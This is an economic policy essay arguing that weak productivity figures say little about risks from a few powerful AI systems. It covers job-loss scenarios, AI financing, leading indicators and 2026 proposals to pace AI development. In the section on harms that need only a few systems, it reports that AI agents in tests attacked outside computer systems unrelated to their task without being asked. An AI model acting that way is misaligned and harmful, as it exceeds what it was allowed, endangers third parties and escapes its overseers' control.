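Weak productivity figures are reassuring about harms that grow with the number of people and firms using AI, such as job loss. They provide almost no evidence about the risk of a cyberattack or laboratory accident, which needs only one capable system and could happen in a year when output per hour grew an ordinary 2%.

### Harms that grow with use

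Employers that use AI to produce as much as before with fewer people raise their output per hour. Suppose AI replaced 5% of all workers over three years with no loss of output, and none of them found another job. Output per hour would rise 5.3%, adding about 1.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Growth rose by about as much at the start of the 1997–2005 productivity boom. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 2019, so AI is very unlikely to have removed jobs on that scale.

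Smaller job losses could go unnoticed in productivity figures. If AI removed a fifth of the jobs in occupations that employ 2% of workers, output per hour would rise only 0.4% in total. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but they judge the overall effect on the labour market to be small and mixed.

According to Fortune (2026), an analysis by Anthropic's Peter McCrory, drawing on 18 months of the company's internal work, similarly found no significant effect on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. His claim is about the future, so the labour statistics of 2026 can't settle it.

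Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models job loss and growth under a set of scenarios. Unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal growth rate. Knowledge workers lose jobs and pay only when growth is faster than any in history. In the most extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4% a year by 2030 and unemployment reaches 11.9%. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and the model leaves out recessions and financial crises. If the model is roughly right, mass unemployment caused by AI would come with unmistakably fast growth, so a year of ordinary growth is good evidence that it hasn't started but much weaker evidence about 2030.

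Productivity figures are less useful for judging who gains. Output per hour can grow 2% whether the whole gain goes to the owners of software or every worker's pay rises 2%. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) treats the sharing of gains as the central difficulty if AI becomes a general substitute for labour. Labour's share of national income would be a better measure of how gains are shared.

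### Harms that need only a few systems

If ten people used a model to break into computer networks, adoption rates would not change, and the damage would barely appear in productivity figures. GDP counts what an economy produces, so an attack that destroyed $50 billion of data and equipment would lower GDP only through lost production, and spending on repairs would add to it.

In mid-2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked outside computer systems during tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes the most serious case, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal. In the same months, economists were finding only small effects of AI on productivity and employment.

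Incidents with minimal damage show that the damage was small at the abilities those systems had, but they are weaker evidence that more capable systems pose a small risk. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's judgment, not a calculation, but the productivity data is not evidence for or against it.

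Low adoption could even make some of these harms worse, because an attacker with one good system could threaten many unprotected organizations. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. A hospital that hasn't adopted AI gets no such help. Wide adoption brings a different danger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is making financial firms more interconnected through common technologies and providers, so one failure could reach many of them.

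An overall judgment of risk should therefore change less than a timeline does. Suppose, for illustration, that someone estimates a 4% chance of a disaster in the next five years from wide use of AI and a 6% chance from a few powerful systems. If an ordinary year of productivity growth lowers the first estimate by a quarter and hardly changes the second, the total falls from about 10% to about 9%. The total can't fall by much when most of the risk comes from a few systems.

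### The costs of two errors

People who wait for the statistics will sometimes wait too long, and people who act on a boom will sometimes find that it fades.

| | Large changes are near | The boom does not last |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait for the statistics** | Safety rules and income support arrive after people need them | Little is lost |
| **Act on early evidence** | Rules, safety staff and income support are ready in time | Lenders lose money on data centres without enough customers, and useful products arrive later than they could have |

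Taking a precaution can require much less evidence than lending money. Suppose a precaution costs $1 for every $20 of losses it would prevent if large changes are near. It is worth taking when the chance of such changes is above 5%. A lender who earns $6 on each $100 if the boom lasts, and loses $40 if it doesn't, needs the chance of a lasting boom to be above about 87%. The same forecast could therefore justify taking the precaution and refusing the loan.

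Critics of precaution would dispute the cost of 1 unit. If slowing down costs 5 units, the precaution is justified only if the chance is at least 25%. Amodei wants a slower pace, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

So far, investors have responded to the early evidence much more than regulators have. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Including chip makers and data centre operators, the borrowing exceeds the UK government's.

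The Bank is partly concerned about the form of the financing, which it calls "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". When a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, a fall in demand for AI hurts the chip maker as both supplier and shareholder. The Bank also reports repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn.

Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 5% to buy chips that last five years. It has to pay back about $23 billion a year. If the chips earn $15 billion a year after running costs, the company falls $8 billion short every year, and the chips will sell for little if rivals are selling theirs too. Good productivity figures would not necessarily prevent this. Output per hour grew 4.8% in 2002, after technology shares had collapsed. Lenders lose money when growth falls short of what the loans depended on, even if it is strong by ordinary standards.

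### Deciding before the data arrive

The Federal Reserve faced a smaller version of this choice in 1996, when its chairman believed the official productivity figures were wrong. It did not raise interest rates that year, and later revisions showed that growth had been much stronger than first reported.

Anderson and Kliesen describe Alan Greenspan's approach as risk management when nobody knows the probabilities. The policymaker gathers as much information as possible, estimates the chances of each outcome, and acts forcefully to hedge against the catastrophic ones. Greenspan therefore gave less weight to GDP and more to data on individual industries and to pay, prices and profits.

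Industry data can show productivity gains that don't raise GDP. Many industries sell mainly to other businesses, so their gains reach GDP only through their customers' products. A chip maker can double its output per hour while its customers leave the chips idle. The same problem can arise with AI when software teams write far more code than their colleagues can review.

Greenspan's judgment was also hard for others to check. Anderson and Kliesen find that the committee's views shifted with consumer and business sentiment, which nobody had a model of. Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis called Greenspan's method a black box, though they thought it good enough for making policy. Even when the committee agreed on the facts, it did not agree on what to do. It first welcomed faster productivity growth, then came to see it as an inflation risk, because higher profits and share prices increased spending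 immediately while most of the extra output would come later.

The 1996 decision is a good precedent for reversible choices. The committee meets about every six weeks, so it could have raised rates soon after discovering a mistake. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back. Greenspan had also raised a false alarm in 1992, partly on the word of executives. Executives in 2026 who report leaps in AI ability are often selling AI, which is another reason to look for evidence they don't control.

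### Measures that move earlier

Several measures could change well before productivity does. Each has its own way of misleading.

| Measure | What it shows | Delay | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of AI work at a given ability | How fast suppliers are improving | Days | Companies may be cutting their margins |
| Chip prices | The balance of demand and supply | Weeks to months | A rise can mean strong demand or a shortage |
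| AI company revenue | What customers will pay | Weeks after each quarter, for listed companies | Customers may be experimenting, or spending their suppliers' money |
| Remote Labor Index | How often AI matches a professional on a freelance project | Almost none after a model's release | Projects are tidier than jobs |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How close AI is to improving itself | Unknown, because companies choose what to disclose | Code is only part of research |

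In the 1990s, falling chip prices were an early sign of faster productivity growth. In 2026, memory chip prices have risen because demand from data centres exceeds what factories can make. Carollo and colleagues think price rises linked to AI have been large enough to push up overall inflation. A forecaster who learned from the 1990s that only falling chip prices signal progress would wrongly take the 2026 rise as evidence against progress.

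The price of a given amount of AI work is a better guide. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it fell about 94% a year. Carollo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If running costs fell by the same factor, prices would fall 67%. The rest of the decline has to come from sources such as better chips or thinner profit margins, and margins can't keep shrinking for long.

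Revenue is better evidence than survey answers, because a business that renews its AI subscription every month presumably expects to gain at least what it pays. Users can be wrong about what they gain, as the METR trial showed, but circular financing is a larger problem. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it on the same company's data centres, the cloud company's sales rise by $10 billion without any outside customer. Spending by businesses with no investment ties to their suppliers would be more informative than total revenue.

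The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* describes the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark the center created with the data company Scale AI to test whether AI can complete real freelance projects done on a computer. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. According to Anthropic's figures for November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3% and two other leading models scored about 21%.

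A simple calculation shows why such a rise could suddenly matter. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200 for a job. Trying an AI first costs $5, and checking its work takes $40 of the client's time. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. The expected cost of trying the AI first is $45 plus $200 times the chance that it fails.

| Chance that the AI succeeds | Expected cost ($) | Saving against the freelancer ($) |
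|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 240 | −40 |
| 21% | 203 | −3 |
| 41.3% | 162 | 38 |

At these prices, a client who tries the AI loses money until its success rate passes 22.5%. Between two releases, the sensible choice can therefore change from never using AI to always trying it, with no earlier sign in productivity figures. The index could still overstate what happens next, because a freelance project comes with a definite brief, while many employees spend their days working out what the brief should be. A client may also find a bad result harder to spot than the example assumes.

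**AI's share of AI research** would be the most useful measure for anyone worried that AI will speed up its own development, but it has no standard definition. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models were producing most of the code at major AI companies, but "most" could mean very different speedups. If AI does half the work in a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Experiments that wait for computing power don't speed up at all, so the true gain is smaller. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could measure AI's share, which would greatly reduce reliance on what companies choose to publish.

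### What would trigger the proposals of 2026

Capability and security incidents, rather than economic data, drove the calls to slow AI down in 2026. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) attributes them to a summer of leaps in ability. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if it ever becomes necessary. In September, a coalition organised around binding standards wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response (ARI, 2026).

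*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's plan for a law, and Parekh adds details of its waiting periods and thresholds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the main bills in Congress, including the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. The last two rows of the table, taken from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, cover workers' incomes instead of AI development.

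| Proposal | What it would do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | Keep a new model out of capability research for 14 days | The model advances the frontier |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, and block some training and releases | A model is significantly more capable, or its abilities outrun its safeguards |
| SAFE AI Act | Limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used to develop models, and allow emergency halts | A regulator's decision, or a serious and immediate danger |
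| MONITOR Act | Require government approval | A company wants to release an advanced model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Block a model | A threat of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Anthropic's labour policies | Expand unemployment insurance, then replace incomes for longer | Unemployment of 10%, then unprecedented unemployment |
| OpenAI's safety nets | Expand cash support, training and wage insurance | Disruption from AI passes a set threshold |

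None of the proposals to pace AI development has an economic trigger. The $1 billion in Anthropic's draft is an amount of harm, not of AI use or output. Leaving out economic triggers seems right for dangers that a few systems could cause. A rule that slowed development once output per hour had grown 5% a year for three years could not take effect until about 40 days after the third year ended, and statisticians would still be revising the figures. AI can improve a lot in that time, as the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

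Even proposals with the right triggers could be slow. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, by then developers could do about five times as much with the same computing power.

For income support, an economic trigger makes sense because the statistic measures the harm directly. If the trigger is a 10% unemployment rate, the government also doesn't need to know why people lost their jobs. OpenAI's version is harder to apply, because officials would have to separate disruption caused by AI from an ordinary recession, and the national accounts have no category for AI. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* points out that Anthropic's measures also depend on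 first improving economic measurement.

Anthropic comes closest to linking the pace of AI to economics. It suggests that if AI becomes a general substitute for labour, governments should consider how fast firms adopt it and pay them to manage job losses gradually. This would slow adoption, for which employment data are the right evidence, but companies could still develop stronger models.
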